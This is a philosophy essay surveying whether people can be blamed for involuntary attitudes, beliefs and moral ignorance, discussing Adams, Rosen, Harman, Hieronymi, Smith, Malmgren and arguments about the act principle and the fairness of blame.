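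Adams thinks the search for an earlier choice rests on the assumption that moral questions can only be about what to do. On that assumption, asking what attitudes we ought to have can only mean asking what attitudes we ought to try to develop. He agrees that we ought to try, but thinks we also ought to succeed.

### Repentance

Many people find this unfair to someone who acquired bad motives through her upbringing and is struggling against them. Adams allows that she may be no worse overall than someone who never had such motives, because she deserves praise for the struggle as well as blame for the motives. He then argues that her struggle supports his view.

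We give people credit for trying to improve themselves only if they try for a decent reason. Suppose a man works hard to get rid of offensive attitudes, but only because he is curious to see whether he can. Adams would give him no credit. The man's lack of a better motive is involuntary, but it is enough to deny him credit for his voluntary efforts. But a defender of the act principle can accept this, because the effort may be the object of our judgement and the motive only its ground.

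Adams's other point is harder to accommodate. Someone who sincerely struggles against his own ingratitude is normally repenting, and a person who repents reproaches himself for being ungrateful. He sees his ingratitude as his own opposition to the woman's generosity, rather than as something that has happened to him, like a toothache. If he tells himself that he can't help it, he makes it easier to stay ungrateful, and he will think her more responsible than she is for what has gone wrong between them.

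The benefits of self-reproach do not prove that the ungrateful man deserves it, since people can benefit from false beliefs. Adams treats these benefits as a secondary reason. His main reason is that we really are responsible for our attitudes, and the evidence for this is that repenting of an attitude makes sense to us. A volitionist would have to say that the man should repent only of what he did, or failed to do, about his ingratitude, and not of the ingratitude itself, which he is most likely to be sorry for.

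### Which states of mind count

If people can be to blame for involuntary states, we need to know why nobody is to blame for having pneumonia or no talent for music. Adams is more confident about particular cases than about any general theory, but he tentatively suggests that we are directly responsible for a state if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a state of mind.
2. It is directed at something, as anger is directed at a person and a belief at what is believed.
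3. In having it, the person is responding, consciously or not, to data "rich enough to permit a fairly adequate ethical appreciation" of what it is directed at.

Pneumonia fails the first condition, and low intelligence fails the second. Hunger fails the third because it is a primitive response to a physical stimulus. Many of young children's feelings also fail the third, because the children have not experienced enough to appreciate what those feelings are about. Adams leaves open whether a general irritability, directed at nothing in particular, could be blameworthy.

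A state that meets all three conditions may still be innocent. Someone who wakes up on a working day wanting to go to the beach is responsible for the desire, but there is nothing wrong with it, even if it would be wrong to go. A desire to hurt people is wicked even if capital punishment is just and the desire leads someone to become an executioner.

The three conditions may include too much. A mother with severe postnatal depression may feel nothing for her baby, though she has all the information she needs to appreciate the child's importance. Adams treats the lack of a feeling as having the same object the feeling would have had, so her state seems to meet the conditions. He could exclude it, because he allows for a further proviso about insanity and anything else that prevents a person from being herself. But then we need a way to decide which of a person's states are really her own,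 and the three conditions don't provide one.

### The Hitler Youth graduate

Adams extends his view to beliefs by criticising Alan Donagan, who held in *The Theory of Morality* (1977) that ignorance is culpable if and only if it results from negligence. Donagan compared two officers who do not understand their duty to noncombatants. One trained at Sandhurst or West Point, the British and American military academies, and is certainly culpable for his ignorance. The other grew up in the Hitler Youth and might not be, since it may be due to a bad education rather than his own negligence.

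Adams thinks that the Hitler Youth graduate is also to blame. The graduate's beliefs are heinous, and holding them is reprehensible even if he never gets a chance to act on them, because they are part of what he is morally, however he acquired them. He may also be a victim of his education, which gives him a claim to mercy but does not exempt him from blame. He meets Adams's third condition because he knows that the noncombatants are human beings, and nobody needs to have told him that they have rights.

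Adams also denies that careful thought is enough to excuse a moral error. He imagines a professional moralist who has spent his life refining and testing his principles, and has sincerely arrived at a bizarre system that suits his dislike of humanity. Adams is sure that this man is culpable for his inhumane opinions. Rosen, by contrast, concludes that Truman would not be to blame for ordering the bombing of Hiroshima if the order was wrong but he gave it after scrupulously reviewing the arguments. These verdicts are compatible if the moralist's dislike of people explains his error and nothing similar explains Truman's. In that case, how carefully each man thought does not settle whether he is to blame.

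Adams holds that how the graduate came by his beliefs makes no difference to his blameworthiness, which is the hardest part of his view to accept. Mason (2015), in *Moral ignorance and blameworthiness*, distinguishes the ordinary blameworthiness of people who know they are doing wrong from the "objective" blameworthiness of people whose moral ignorance shows bad will. She thinks an unfortunate upbringing can undermine the objective kind. One of her cases is Susan Wolf's character JoJo, whose father, an evil dictator, raised him to admire and copy his cruelty. Adams would presumably say that JoJo deserves blame but also mercy, whereas on Mason's view he may deserve less blame to begin with. On Schmidt's intermediate view, people are directly responsible for their attitudes, but how much indirect control they had affects how strongly, and sometimes in what way, we should blame them.

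### The ancient slaveholder

Rosen's best-known example of moral ignorance is a slaveholder in the ancient Near East. In the 1999 notes, the slaveholder is a Sumerian lord who buys and sells people captured in battle or unable to pay their debts, forces them to work, and separates families when it suits him. Everyone around him thinks being a slave is bad, as being ill is bad, but nobody has suggested that owning one is wrong. Rosen thinks it would have taken "a moral genius" to see that it was. The lord may have been as thoughtful and conscientious as we can reasonably expect anyone to be. Rosen concludes that we should condemn slavery and regret that history made such ignorance possible, but should not hold the lord's injustice against him.

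Rosen gives a more recent example to show that this verdict does not depend on historical distance. In 1952 an ordinary American father saves money to send his sons to college but not his daughters. Rosen thinks the father should apologise when his daughters reproach him years later, but that he has a good defence, even if using it would be unseemly. He would have had to invent a new moral sensibility to see a reason to act differently. On Rosen's view, he should feel regret rather than guilt, as a careful driver would after injuring someone through no fault of his own.

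Adams doesn't think that blame for a belief requires negligence, but he grants that people may need some idea of a workable alternative to appreciate the injustice of a social system, and that their education may leave them innocently unable to imagine one. The Sumerian lord could therefore have an excuse for thinking that slavery was permissible. That excuse wouldn't necessarily cover his feeling nothing when he sells a woman away from her children, since he can see her grief and doesn't need a theory of society to be moved by it.

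### Motivated ignorance

In a 1994 paper, Michele Moody-Adams argued that a slaveholder's culture is not enough to make him blameless, because he may not have wanted to see that slavery was wrong. According to Mason, Moody-Adams also suspects that we excuse slaveholders partly because we identify with them and realise that we would have done the same in their place.

Mason thinks this explanation fits many cases, such as a newspaper editor who demands a story and tells his staff not to let him know if they are hacking phones. But this case doesn't pose a problem for the act principle, since giving that instruction is an act, and the editor gives it because he knows, or half knows, what his staff are doing.

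A better test would be a slaveholder who believes in slavery because it suits him, and who never avoids an argument against it because nobody offers him one. If he is to blame for believing out of self-interest, no act explains why he is to blame. But it would be hard to show that self-interest explains his belief, since slavery benefits him either way. In Rosen's example, everyone accepts slavery, including people who own no slaves and gain nothing from it, which suggests that the belief has other causes.

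### False moral belief as a failure to care

Harman thinks that people can be blameworthy for false moral beliefs even if they did not want to be ignorant and took proper care in forming their beliefs. In one of her cases, a man grows up in a Mafia family and comes to believe that he owes complete loyalty to the family business and nothing to outsiders. He knows that other people disagree, but thinks they have been fooled. He kills a shopkeeper who refuses to pay for protection.

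FitzPatrick argued that a ruthless businessman must have handled his beliefs badly, because the morality of what he does is not a hard question. Harman replies that moral knowledge is seldom that easy to get. She describes a businessman whose brother criticises his practices. He is troubled by this, discusses it at length with his brother and others, and concludes that economic progress always has casualties. She thinks many real businesspeople have thought as carefully and reached similar conclusions.

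Harman proposes that we have a moral obligation to *believe* the moral truths relevant to our actions, and not only to inquire into them. To explain why breaking this obligation can be blameworthy, she suggests extending Nomy Arpaly's view that an act is blameworthy if it results from caring too little about what matters morally. This means caring about things like other people's suffering, and not just about doing whatever is right. Harman adds that believing an act is wrong because it would hurt someone is one way of caring about the hurt. The Mafia man knows that the shopkeeper will die, and in concluding that the killing is permissible, he fails to care enough about the shopkeeper's death. A false moral belief that rests on a blameless mistake of fact does not show this failure, so it is not blameworthy.

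One objection is that the Mafia man's belief might be reasonable, given what he has heard from people he trusts. Harman thinks that people who know the facts of what they are doing often have enough evidence that it is wrong. But if the Mafia man's belief turned out to be justified, she would still blame him for it, and say that he was unlucky to be in circumstances that made him a morally bad person. This is hard to accept, because it means blaming someone for believing what his evidence supports.

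We can deny that moral ignorance excuses wrongdoing without going this far. In *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, Alvarez and Littlejohn (2017) defend what they call the asymmetry thesis, that blameless ignorance of fact excuses people in a way that moral ignorance does not. They discuss an employer, Ayn, who knows what her demands do to her workers but does not see that demanding so much is wrong. They think it would be strange if a man were culpable for extorting money when he regarded it as immoral, but not when he didn't. Their thesis is about blame for acts, so a defender of the act principle can accept it and hold Ayn directly to blame for exploiting her workers.

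Only Harman's further claim, that the belief is also blameworthy, conflicts with the act principle. She argues that if a person is to blame for a wrong he believed permissible, he is also to blame for that belief. Clarke rejects a parallel claim about Carol. He thinks she is to blame for leaving the hot plate on but perhaps not for forgetting it. Someone who agrees with him about Carol could say something similar about the Mafia man.

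Most people seem to judge acts and beliefs alike. In *The exculpatory potential of moral ignorance*, Theisen and Andow (2026) report two experiments in which 500 participants in total judged how much people deserved blame for everyday wrongs and for not knowing that these were wrong. The two kinds of blame were strongly correlated. Ignorance that resulted from biased moral evidence reduced both only slightly, and whether the person had met her procedural obligations made no consistent difference.

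These results support Harman less strongly than they first appear to. When Theisen and Andow looked only at participants who had passed checks on whether they accepted the stories' descriptions, ignorance seemed to excuse considerably more when the person had met her obligations but had biased evidence. Only a third of participants passed both checks for that combination. Theisen and Andow suggest that many people are reluctant to believe that a conscientious person could be unable to discover the moral truth. If so, some participants may have blamed the person for the belief because they assumed she had been careless, which a volitionist would also look for.

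### Blame or a low opinion

Lawrence Blum, whose view Adams discusses, agrees that racist feelings and beliefs are moral faults and that we may think poorly of a person for them. But he denies that we may blame the person for them, because they are not voluntary. Levy (2005), in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, likewise distinguishes being bad from being blameworthy.

Adams finds it odd to say that he thinks poorly of a man for being thoroughly selfish but does not blame him. He suspects the disagreement is about more than the word "blame", so he turns to how we may treat people. He agrees that no state, university or club should punish someone for a feeling or belief alone. But punishing requires authority, while anyone affected by a person's attitude may be entitled to reproach him for it, as a child may reproach a parent. Adams's examples include "You don't really feel sorry for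 what you've done!" and a complaint that someone feels nothing about what the speaker is going through. He considers reproach a form of blame and thinks such reproaches are sometimes deserved.

Reproaching someone involves more than thinking badly of them. A woman who complains that her husband feels nothing about her illness is hurt, and she wants him to recognise that he has let her down. Blum could answer that she is asking him to try harder. But Adams thinks that she may still reproach him even if he has been trying without success, though it would be unmerciful to go on doing it for long. A defender of the act principle would say that in that case she should be sad rather than resentful. People differ about this, but it is not obvious that her resentment would be a mistake.

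The Hitler Youth graduate is a less convincing case if he never acts on his beliefs. Our horror at him could be a judgement that he is a bad person, and we have no particular complaint against him. Someone from a group he despises might have a complaint, but it is easier to see what the ungrateful man owes his benefactor than what the graduate owes people he will never meet.

### Whether factual ignorance can be a sin

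Some of Adams's examples of blameworthy ignorance concern nonmoral matters, such as failing to notice other people's feelings, thinking the members of some group less capable than they are, and having too high an opinion of one's own achievements. In his view, how much a man should blame himself for missing someone's feelings depends less on how hard he was trying to notice them than on whether he has the respect and concern he should have for that person. Paul is more to blame if he overlooked his wife's tears because her moods don't interest him than if he cares about her and failed to see them.

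Paul may be directly to blame for his indifference, and only derivatively for his ignorance. The blame for his ignorance would then derive from another mental state, not from an act. But Adams thinks an offensive belief can be part of a bad attitude and not just an effect of it. Believing that certain people lack rights is part of having contempt for them. The same seems true of some factual beliefs, such as the belief that a whole people is stupid.

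The surgeon's ignorance of her patient's blood type is different, because it need not express or include any attitude towards him. The same goes for Anne's belief that the cyanide is sugar. Harman points out that none of Anne's beliefs could be a basis for blaming her, whereas the slaveholder at least knows that he is enslaving people. This fits the finding in *Does Non-Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (Kissinger-Knox, Aragon and Mizrahi) that people's judgements of blame depend on whether an agent knew the facts.

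Failing to put facts together is harder to classify. In an example of Harman's, someone smells gas during a blackout and lights a match to find her way out, without realising that this could cause an explosion. Harman thinks she may be to blame for not realising this, even though no step she could have taken would have ensured that she did. *When is Failure to Realize Something Exculpatory?* (Harman 2017) argues that failing to realise something one has enough evidence for is sometimes an excuse, but that failing to realise a moral truth generally is not. The gas example does not require direct blame for ignorance, though, because we could instead blame the person only for lighting the match, as with Carol's hot plate.

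Hazlett (2024), in *From Doxastic Blame to Doxastic Shame*, suggests another response to plain ignorance. A prominent historian, about to give a lecture, finds that she has forgotten some basic facts about her subject through no fault of her own. Hazlett thinks that only actions can be blameworthy, which amounts to the blanket principle, so the historian is not to blame for her ignorance. But it may still be fitting for her to feel ashamed of it, because shame requires only that she has fallen short of what others could legitimately expect of her.

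This is a plausible account of the historian, and perhaps of a surgeon who is not to blame for forgetting but is still mortified. It fits ingratitude less well, because shame is a response to oneself. Shame could explain how the ungrateful man feels when he recognises his attitude, but not why the woman who helped him might be entitled to resent it.

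## Beliefs and emotions as answers a person can be asked to defend

When the woman who helped the ungrateful man asks him why he resents her, she wants to know what he thinks she has done to deserve it. If she asked him why he had pneumonia, she would be asking for its cause. In "Responsibility for Believing", Hieronymi builds a theory on this difference. She argues that people who believe, resent or fear something have answered a question about it, and are responsible for that answer even though they could not have chosen it as they choose an act.

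### From "Why?" to responsibility

Hieronymi starts with a weak notion that she calls answerability. A person is answerable for something if others can rightly ask for her reasons for it. The notion comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), in which a special sense of the question "Why?" applies to whatever a person does intentionally. Someone who asks a man in this sense why he is pumping water is asking for his reasons, not for what caused his arms to move. If he replies that he has no particular reason, he has still answered the question, just as "none" answers the question of how much money he has in his pocket. But if he says that he did not know he was pumping water, he denies that the question applies.

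So the question can apply even if the man had no reason. Hieronymi thinks it applies because the man has settled whether to pump the water, and we are asking what considerations, if any, he based his answer on.

We can similarly ask people why they believe something. If a woman thinks that the butler did it, we want to hear her evidence that he did, not how the idea got into her head. On Hieronymi's account, to believe that he did it is to have settled for oneself whether he did. The woman need not have deliberated and reached a verdict, because having settled the question is the same thing as having the belief. The account therefore also covers beliefs that people have never consciously examined.

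The last step is from answerability to moral responsibility. A person's answers about what is true, what matters and what to do make up her view of the world and of the people in it. According to Hieronymi, these answers constitute the quality of her will, which Strawson thought resentment and gratitude respond to. If a man believes that his wife's opinions are not worth hearing, the belief is part of how he regards her, not a symptom of some further attitude. We assess this part of a person's mind whenever we praise or blame her, so she is open to moral assessment for anything that belongs to it. The assessment will usually be neutral. For example, she is responsible for choosing vanilla ice cream over chocolate, but nobody has reason to object.

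A defender of the act principle can resist this step. Hieronymi calls the quality of a person's will the "object" of moral assessment, meaning what we judge when we assess that person. But this may be only the ground of blame, like the brother's enjoyment of his sister's worry when he refuses her a loan. To show that people are directly to blame for their attitudes, Hieronymi still needs cases like Adams's, in which there is no act to hold against the person. Her theory does explain why blame would make sense in such cases. If the refusal matters because it reveals how the brother regards his sister, it is hard to see why she should need a refusal in order to blame him once she knows how he regards her.

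### Why nobody can believe voluntarily

Philosophers often contrast believing with things we can do "just like that", such as raising a hand. Hieronymi points out that believing differs just as much from rearranging the furniture, which is voluntary but takes time and effort. So speed is not what makes an activity voluntary. Saying that we do voluntary things by deciding to do them does not fully explain the difference either, because people also decide what to believe in one sense, as when a teacher decides whether an essay deserves an A.

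Hieronymi locates the difference in the reasons for which a person can decide to do something. A woman can rearrange the furniture to save space, to please her husband, to annoy him or to relieve her boredom. Believing that it will rain might also please her husband, but she cannot come to believe it for that reason. Hieronymi therefore counts an activity as voluntary if a person does it by deciding to, and can decide to do it for any reason she thinks shows it is worth doing.

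Hieronymi argues that believing does not pass this test, even though people can produce beliefs in themselves, as in Feldman's example of the light switch. Someone might take a pill that erases his memory of a friend's betrayal so that he will believe the friend has always been loyal. On her view, he voluntarily *brings it about* that he believes this. Anyone who believes that a friend has been loyal is answerable for reasons that bear on whether the friend has been loyal. The comfort of believing it bears only on whether the belief would be good to have. If the thought of comfort convinces him that it would be, he may then take the pill.

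Hieronymi denies that this reveals any weakness in our powers. People can answer a question however they see fit, but not for reasons they think bear only on some other question. The same holds for fear, resentment, gratitude and caring about someone. A hostage might be safer if he felt grateful to his captors, but that does not show that they have done anything to deserve gratitude. Imagining a beach, by contrast, is voluntary, because it does not involve taking a view about anything.

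Hieronymi argues that intending is not voluntary either. Suppose a woman is unhappy that her partner does not intend to marry her. She cares little about the wedding or the legal arrangement and only wants him to have the intention. He would gladly form it if he never had to marry her. But he cannot, because intending to marry her means having settled that he will, and he does not see her pleasure in his intention as a reason to marry. Gregory Kavka's 1983 "toxin puzzle" has the same structure. A billionaire offers a large prize for intending to drink a mildly harmful toxin, whether or not the person then drinks it.

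This is a problem for anyone who excludes beliefs from direct blame because they are not voluntary. They would have to exclude intentions for the same reason, yet intentions are central to our idea of deliberate wrongdoing. They could reply that forming an intention is an act, so a person can be directly blamed for it whether or not it is voluntary. But then they can't exclude beliefs just for being involuntary, and they need another reason to think that people can be directly blamed only for acts.

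Hieronymi concludes that belief is a central object of responsibility for the same reason that it cannot be voluntary. A person who believes something takes a view of how things are, so she is answerable for the belief and cannot adopt it for just any reason that makes it worth having.

According to Hieronymi, so many people think responsibility requires voluntariness because responsibility for outward conduct often does. If a man cuts off the water by standing on a garden hose without realising it, we learn nothing about what he thinks of the gardener, but we would if he had decided to stand there. Voluntary control connects events in the world to a person's mind, whereas a belief needs no such connection because it is already part of the person's mind.

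She also does not think that people are passive towards their beliefs, as they are towards their digestion. A juror controls her belief about the defendant by thinking about the fingerprints, not by acting on the belief itself. A volitionist will say that this is too little control to make blame fair, but he can no longer assume that choosing is the only way a person can control something.

### Attitudes that depend on judgement

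Hieronymi's theory is a form of attributionism, a family of views on which people are responsible for whatever expresses their evaluative attitudes, whether or not they chose it. The main source of these views is T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), which holds that we are responsible for our "judgment-sensitive attitudes". As Réz (2013) explains in *Responsibility as Attributability*, an ideally rational person would have such an attitude if and only if she made certain judgments. A rational woman who fears a dog because she thinks it dangerous will stop fearing it when she learns that it has no teeth. A headache, by contrast, does not go away when the sufferer learns facts of this kind. For Scanlon, being responsible for an attitude means that others can in principle ask us to defend it with reasons, and to change it if we have no adequate defence.

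Scanlon distinguishes this from substantive responsibility, which concerns who must bear which burdens. A drug user may be open to criticism for taking drugs and still be entitled to help with the consequences. Direct responsibility for an attitude therefore does not by itself determine how others may treat the person who has it.

Réz notes that attributionism makes people only *indirectly* responsible for their actions, insofar as these express attitudes such as intentions. This reverses the act principle, under which a man who despises a colleague can be responsible for his contempt only because of something he did. Attributionists hold that he is responsible for insulting her because of the attitudes that the insult expresses.

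Angela Smith has developed Scanlon's idea in the most detail. In *Control, responsibility, and moral assessment* (Smith 2008), she holds that a person is responsible for something if it reflects their judgement in a way that makes it appropriate, in principle, to ask them to justify it. She adds "in principle" because a person can be responsible even if nobody is in a position to ask. For example, someone who shares a fault may have no standing to complain about it in others, but those others are still responsible for it.

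Smith remembers failing a hearing test at school. The result mortified her, but nobody could reproach her for it, and she had nothing to defend. But if someone calls her selfish, she has to defend herself or admit fault. She thinks that moral criticism always includes this demand, and that the demand makes sense for any attitude that depends on judgement. In E. M. Forster's novel *Howards End*, Margaret is furious with her husband Henry, who once had a mistress but has driven her sister from the house for taking a lover. According to Smith, Margaret blames him for failing to see that the two cases are alike, rather than for a bad choice. A defender of the act principle can blame Henry for turning the sister away, but Margaret would still have had a complaint if he had let her sister stay and merely despised her.

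In *On fundamental responsibility*, Malmgren (2019) asks why people are answerable to standards of rationality for their beliefs and intentions but not for their headaches. She proposes two conditions for this basic kind of responsibility. First, the person must have "direct deliberative leverage" over the state, meaning deliberation can normally produce it without another act or attitude in between. Second, the person must be able to tell, reasonably reliably, which attitudes they have and what their reasons for them are.

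A small child at the top of the stairs can meet the first condition without meeting the second. She imagines falling and does not want to fall, so she forms the intention to stay where she is. Malmgren counts this as a primitive kind of deliberation, although the child need not think of anything *as* a reason. But she is not yet responsible, because she cannot identify her own attitudes and the reasons for them.

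Malmgren explains why this matters by comparing attitudes with stepping on ladybugs. Someone who cannot see has a standing excuse for killing ladybugs underfoot. If human beings had no means of detecting ladybugs, there would be no rule against stepping on them. Similarly, a being that could never tell what it believed, or why, would be exempt from rules about what to believe.

Malmgren's proposal is partly a response to Hieronymi's argument, in a 2014 paper, that the ability to reflect on our attitudes cannot be what makes us responsible for them. Thinking about a belief does not change it. If we add that a person can act on her own mind to change it, we explain her responsibility for attitudes by appeal to an intentional act, but responsibility for intentional acts was part of what needed explaining. Malmgren avoids this circle by holding that deliberation changes attitudes without any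 reflection on them, and that the ability to reflect only removes an excuse we would otherwise have.

Malmgren's second condition, however, creates a difficulty for critics of the act principle. She holds that a person who is blamelessly ignorant of being in a state has an excuse for being in it. Adams blames his ungrateful man even though the man did not know for a long time that he was ungrateful. If the man's ignorance was blameless, Malmgren's account would excuse him.

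### Emotions that persist against judgement

Emotions often conflict with what a person sincerely thinks, which is puzzling if emotions are answers. A man may be afraid of spiders although he believes they are harmless. *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (Smith 2012) says that the man is answerable both for the fear, which involves taking spiders to be dangerous, and for the belief that they are not. We can tell him to think again, because his two judgements cannot both be correct.

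Smith does not hold people responsible for genuine phobias, and she thinks we do not hold people responsible for conditions such as obsessive-compulsive disorder. Someone who calls Joe a coward for not visiting an injured friend will take it back on learning that Joe has a severe form of the disorder. But Joe's fear of contamination also seems to involve a judgement that hospitals are dangerously dirty. Smith calls this a serious concern. She would try to show that in such disorders the fear is not connected with the person's judgements in the right way, but she does not say what connection is missing.

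The line between ordinary fear and phobia is hard to draw, because ordinary fear of spiders also survives the judgement that they are harmless. If surviving that judgement shows that a fear lacks the connection to judgement that responsibility requires, people are not responsible for ordinary fear either. Smith could say that the two differ in degree, since an ordinary fear usually weakens as a person learns more about spiders, whereas a phobia hardly changes. Responsibility for emotions would then come in degrees too, which seems acceptable.

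Hieronymi also calls phobias a difficult case, but she does not think her argument depends on them, because it requires only that the attitudes which plainly reveal a person's moral outlook are not voluntary. So if we excuse the phobic person, it cannot be simply because his fear is not voluntary, since a grudge that is entirely his own is not voluntary either.

David Shoemaker uses a different case to argue that there is a kind of responsibility without answerability. The mother of a serial killer may be unable to stop caring about him, though she judges him to be worthless. Shoemaker thinks her care is not based on any judgement, so it makes no sense to demand that she justify it, but it still reflects on her as a person. Smith replies that the care probably is based on reasons, since a mother who had given the boy up for adoption at birth and never seen him again would presumably not feel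 it. Shoemaker thinks the mother's shared history with her son probably explains her care without justifying it. Smith admits she sees no way to settle the matter by examples.

Their disagreement matters less to the act principle than it might seem. Both think the mother's care reflects on her directly, without any act. But the responses Shoemaker connects with this kind of responsibility are judgements of character, such as calling someone generous or cowardly. A defender of the act principle can accept such judgements and deny that they are blame.

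### Implanted attitudes

Suppose that a hypnotist makes a kind man despise his neighbour. When we ask the man why he despises her, he says that she is lazy and dishonest, and he means it. He seems to have answered the question, and so to be as responsible for his contempt as someone who came to it unaided, but most people would blame the hypnotist.

Hieronymi's account contains the beginnings of a reply. She describes a person's moral personality as a collection of attitudes that adjust to one another and to the world. On the morning after the hypnosis, the man's contempt conflicts with everything he remembers about his neighbour and does not respond to those memories, so it is not yet part of his moral personality in this sense. If he later reinterprets her past kindnesses as manipulation, the contempt becomes harder to separate from his other attitudes, and blaming him for it becomes less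 strange.

Someone who still wants to excuse him can add a condition about how the attitude arose, for instance that nobody produced it by bypassing his ability to assess reasons. This condition does not involve choice, so adding it would not bring back the act principle. But it would fit badly with Adams's claim that it does not matter how the Hitler Youth graduate came by his beliefs. Indoctrination works partly through a child's capacity to assess reasons and partly by preventing its use, so it is unclear whether the graduate would meet the condition.

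### Asking for reasons and blaming

R. Jay Wallace objects that asking for reasons is too common to explain blame. We may criticise a philosopher's opinions about causation because she has no good arguments for them, but this criticism lacks the opprobrium of blaming her for supporting racist hiring. Smith replies that Wallace changes two things at once by comparing a morally neutral belief with a morally objectionable act. If the philosopher believed that women and black people are inferior, criticising that belief would carry the same opprobrium as criticising the hiring. Smith therefore separates the *depth* of a criticism, which depends on whether we can ask the person for a justification, from its *significance*, which depends on the standard she has failed to meet.

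This is a good answer to Wallace's example, but Shoemaker doubts that one kind of responsibility is enough. In one of his examples, Martha drops hints every year about what she wants for her wedding anniversary. Her husband George always misses them and brings her carnations, her least favourite flowers. She is disappointed and gives up hinting. In another, she discovers that George has been having affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks that George is merely answerable for the flowers but accountable for the affairs, and that only accountability makes someone liable to resentment and other sanctions.

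Smith thinks the two failures differ only in seriousness. Martha could just as easily have lost patience over the carnations and resentfully asked George why he bothers. Nothing about George would be different, so it is hard to believe that he would then be responsible in a different sense. Smith's reply shows that we can explain resentment without a separate kind of responsibility. It does not quite show that everything we can ask a person to justify is open to resentment, and Blum and Levy deny that unchosen attitudes are. McKenna (2007), in *Putting the lie on the control condition for moral responsibility*, argues that Smith can answer the charge that her kind of responsibility is shallow, but only with further resources. Though he is in the opposing camp, he concedes that her position has force and ends by proposing a compromise.

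### When there is no answer to defend

False beliefs fit attributionism well. A slaveholder who thinks that slavery is permissible has answered a moral question, and we can ask him why he thinks so. If Hieronymi is right, we can blame him for his ignorance on the basis of that answer, without looking for an earlier act. But many ignorant people have not given a wrong answer. Jill never concluded that it was safe to give the girl nuts; she just did not think of the allergy while she was mixing the cake.

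A person who lacks a belief about something may still have an answer to defend. Alice thinks the powder is equally likely to be sugar or cyanide, and we can ask her why she is unsure. Malmgren points out that we commonly tell people to suspend judgement when they have too little information, which suggests that suspending judgement, like believing, is open to criticism. The problem arises when a person has never considered a matter, or knows something but does not think of it.

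Anscombe's question "Why?" shows the problem. If we ask Jill why she put nuts in the cake, she can say that they taste good. If we ask why she put nuts in a cake for a child who is allergic to them, she will say she didn't realise she was doing that, which rejects the question. If we ask why she forgot, she can give only a cause, such as having had too much to do, because she saw nothing in favour of forgetting.

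Hieronymi allows in her footnotes that someone can be responsible for a result she did not foresee, or even for one that no act of hers produced, if she neglected an obligation concerning it. The neglect then shows something about the quality of her will. But Hieronymi adds that we probably have obligations only to do what we can do voluntarily. A person can often remember where she left her car by deciding to, but she cannot decide to remember something when nothing has brought it to mind. The neglected obligation would therefore have to be to do something like make a note or check a chart. If we extend Hieronymi's theory to forgetting in this way, it traces the blame back to an act or omission, as the act principle requires, but it does not also require the omission to have been a knowing one, as volitionists do.

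Angela Smith's bolder reply is that what we notice, remember and overlook generally reflects what we judge to be important. In a 2005 paper, "Responsibility for Attitudes", she describes forgetting a close friend's birthday and phoning a few days later to apologise. She had not chosen to forget, but she thinks she was responsible, because valuing a friend should normally lead a rational person to remember such things.

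Levy answers that she is responsible only if she could reasonably have been expected to do something that would have made remembering more likely. Smith objects that friends expect us to remember their birthdays, not just to take steps towards remembering. She might also have forgotten to take those steps, and Levy would then have to look for still earlier steps that would have reminded her, which is the regress again. The regress will not worry Levy, who is prepared to find that nobody is to blame, but it shows how far his view is from what friends ordinarily expect of one another.

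Smith's claim works well for George. After several years, not noticing his wife's hints is a poor excuse, because a man who cared what she liked would have noticed by now. A single lapse is much weaker evidence of not caring, because memory also depends on sleep, routine and distraction. Concern for a person can even cause the lapse. A woman might forget her friend's birthday because she has spent the day worrying about the friend's biopsy result. Her lapse resembles that of someone who doesn't care, but it does not express the same judgement.

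Smith explains the irrationality of the man who fears spiders by saying that he is answerable for each of two conflicting attitudes. She might say that this woman is irrational in the same way, but the woman has only one attitude, her affection for her friend, and there is nothing wrong with it. Her affection conflicts with her failure to have a thought. The woman also had no reasons for forgetting, and Smith's 2012 paper says that a demand for justification makes sense only if the person had reasons that we can expect her to defend, even if she has never reflected on them.

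Smith includes "How could you have forgotten our anniversary?" among the everyday demands for justification that people make about things nobody chose. But someone who asks this probably wants an apology, or some assurance that he matters. He does not want to hear reasons for forgetting an anniversary. *Forget about it*, a psychology paper from the University of Aberdeen, found that kinder explanations of forgetting did less harm to a relationship than explanations such as "she isn't invested". Even so, the forgotten person felt less important to the forgetter and less close to them. People evidently do take forgetting as a sign of how much someone cares, as Smith supposes. They may be mistaken in a particular case, and then an apology can be worth making to correct the impression, even if the forgetter was not to blame.

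Even when a lapse comes from indifference, it is unclear what the person is directly responsible for. Suppose a man forgets a friend's birthday because he no longer cares about her. His responsibility for forgetting seems to derive from his responsibility for not caring. If so, it would derive from an attitude and not from an act, and both the act principle and Rosen's source premise would be false. But it would not follow that ignorance is ever an original object of blame. Smith might say that the lapse expresses the man's indifference directly, as an insult might. On Réz's reading of attributionism, however, people are only indirectly responsible for insults too.

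If the surgeon forgot to check the chart because her patients do not matter to her, Smith can blame her without looking for anything she did earlier. If they matter to her a great deal and she simply forgot, neither the lapse nor the failure to check the chart reflects an objectionable judgement, so Smith, unlike Clarke, cannot blame her directly for that omission. Smith has to excuse the surgeon. Rosen would also excuse her if she had not knowingly done wrong earlier, but on a principle that Smith rejects.

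## Whether blame without control is unfair

Volitionists have a moral reason to excuse a surgeon who cared about her patients and simply forgot. Blame hurts, and it seems unfair to hurt someone for a lapse she could not have prevented. The strongest argument for the act principle extends this reasoning to every state of mind.

1. **The burden premise.** Blaming someone imposes a burden on her.
2. **The fairness premise.** It is unfair to burden someone for something she had no reasonable opportunity to avoid.
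3. **The avoidability premise.** People can avoid a state of mind only through acts or omissions that would prevent or remove it.

If all three are true, it is unfair to blame someone for a state of mind unless she could have avoided it by acting differently. This claim is slightly weaker than the act principle. Suppose an ungrateful man once turned down a good opportunity to change. He might now be directly to blame for his ingratitude, and the role of the lost opportunity might just be to make that blame fair. To reach the act principle, a volitionist has to add that the blame for his ingratitude comes from the blame for turning down the opportunity. That is natural to add, but fairness alone doesn't require it.

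### What blame costs the person blamed

No one likes being blamed, as Menges (2014) remarks in *How Not to Defend Moral Blame*, and some philosophers want us to criticise wrongdoers without blaming them. But much blame is private. A woman may resent her brother for years without telling him, or resent a father who is dead. Levy himself asks only when it is appropriate to *have* such attitudes, not when we may express them. It is hard to see how an attitude burdens someone who never learns of it. A volitionist could reply that other people's resentment is bad for us even if we never find out. But then a secret low opinion would be bad for us too, and volitionists allow us to think badly of people for what they cannot help.

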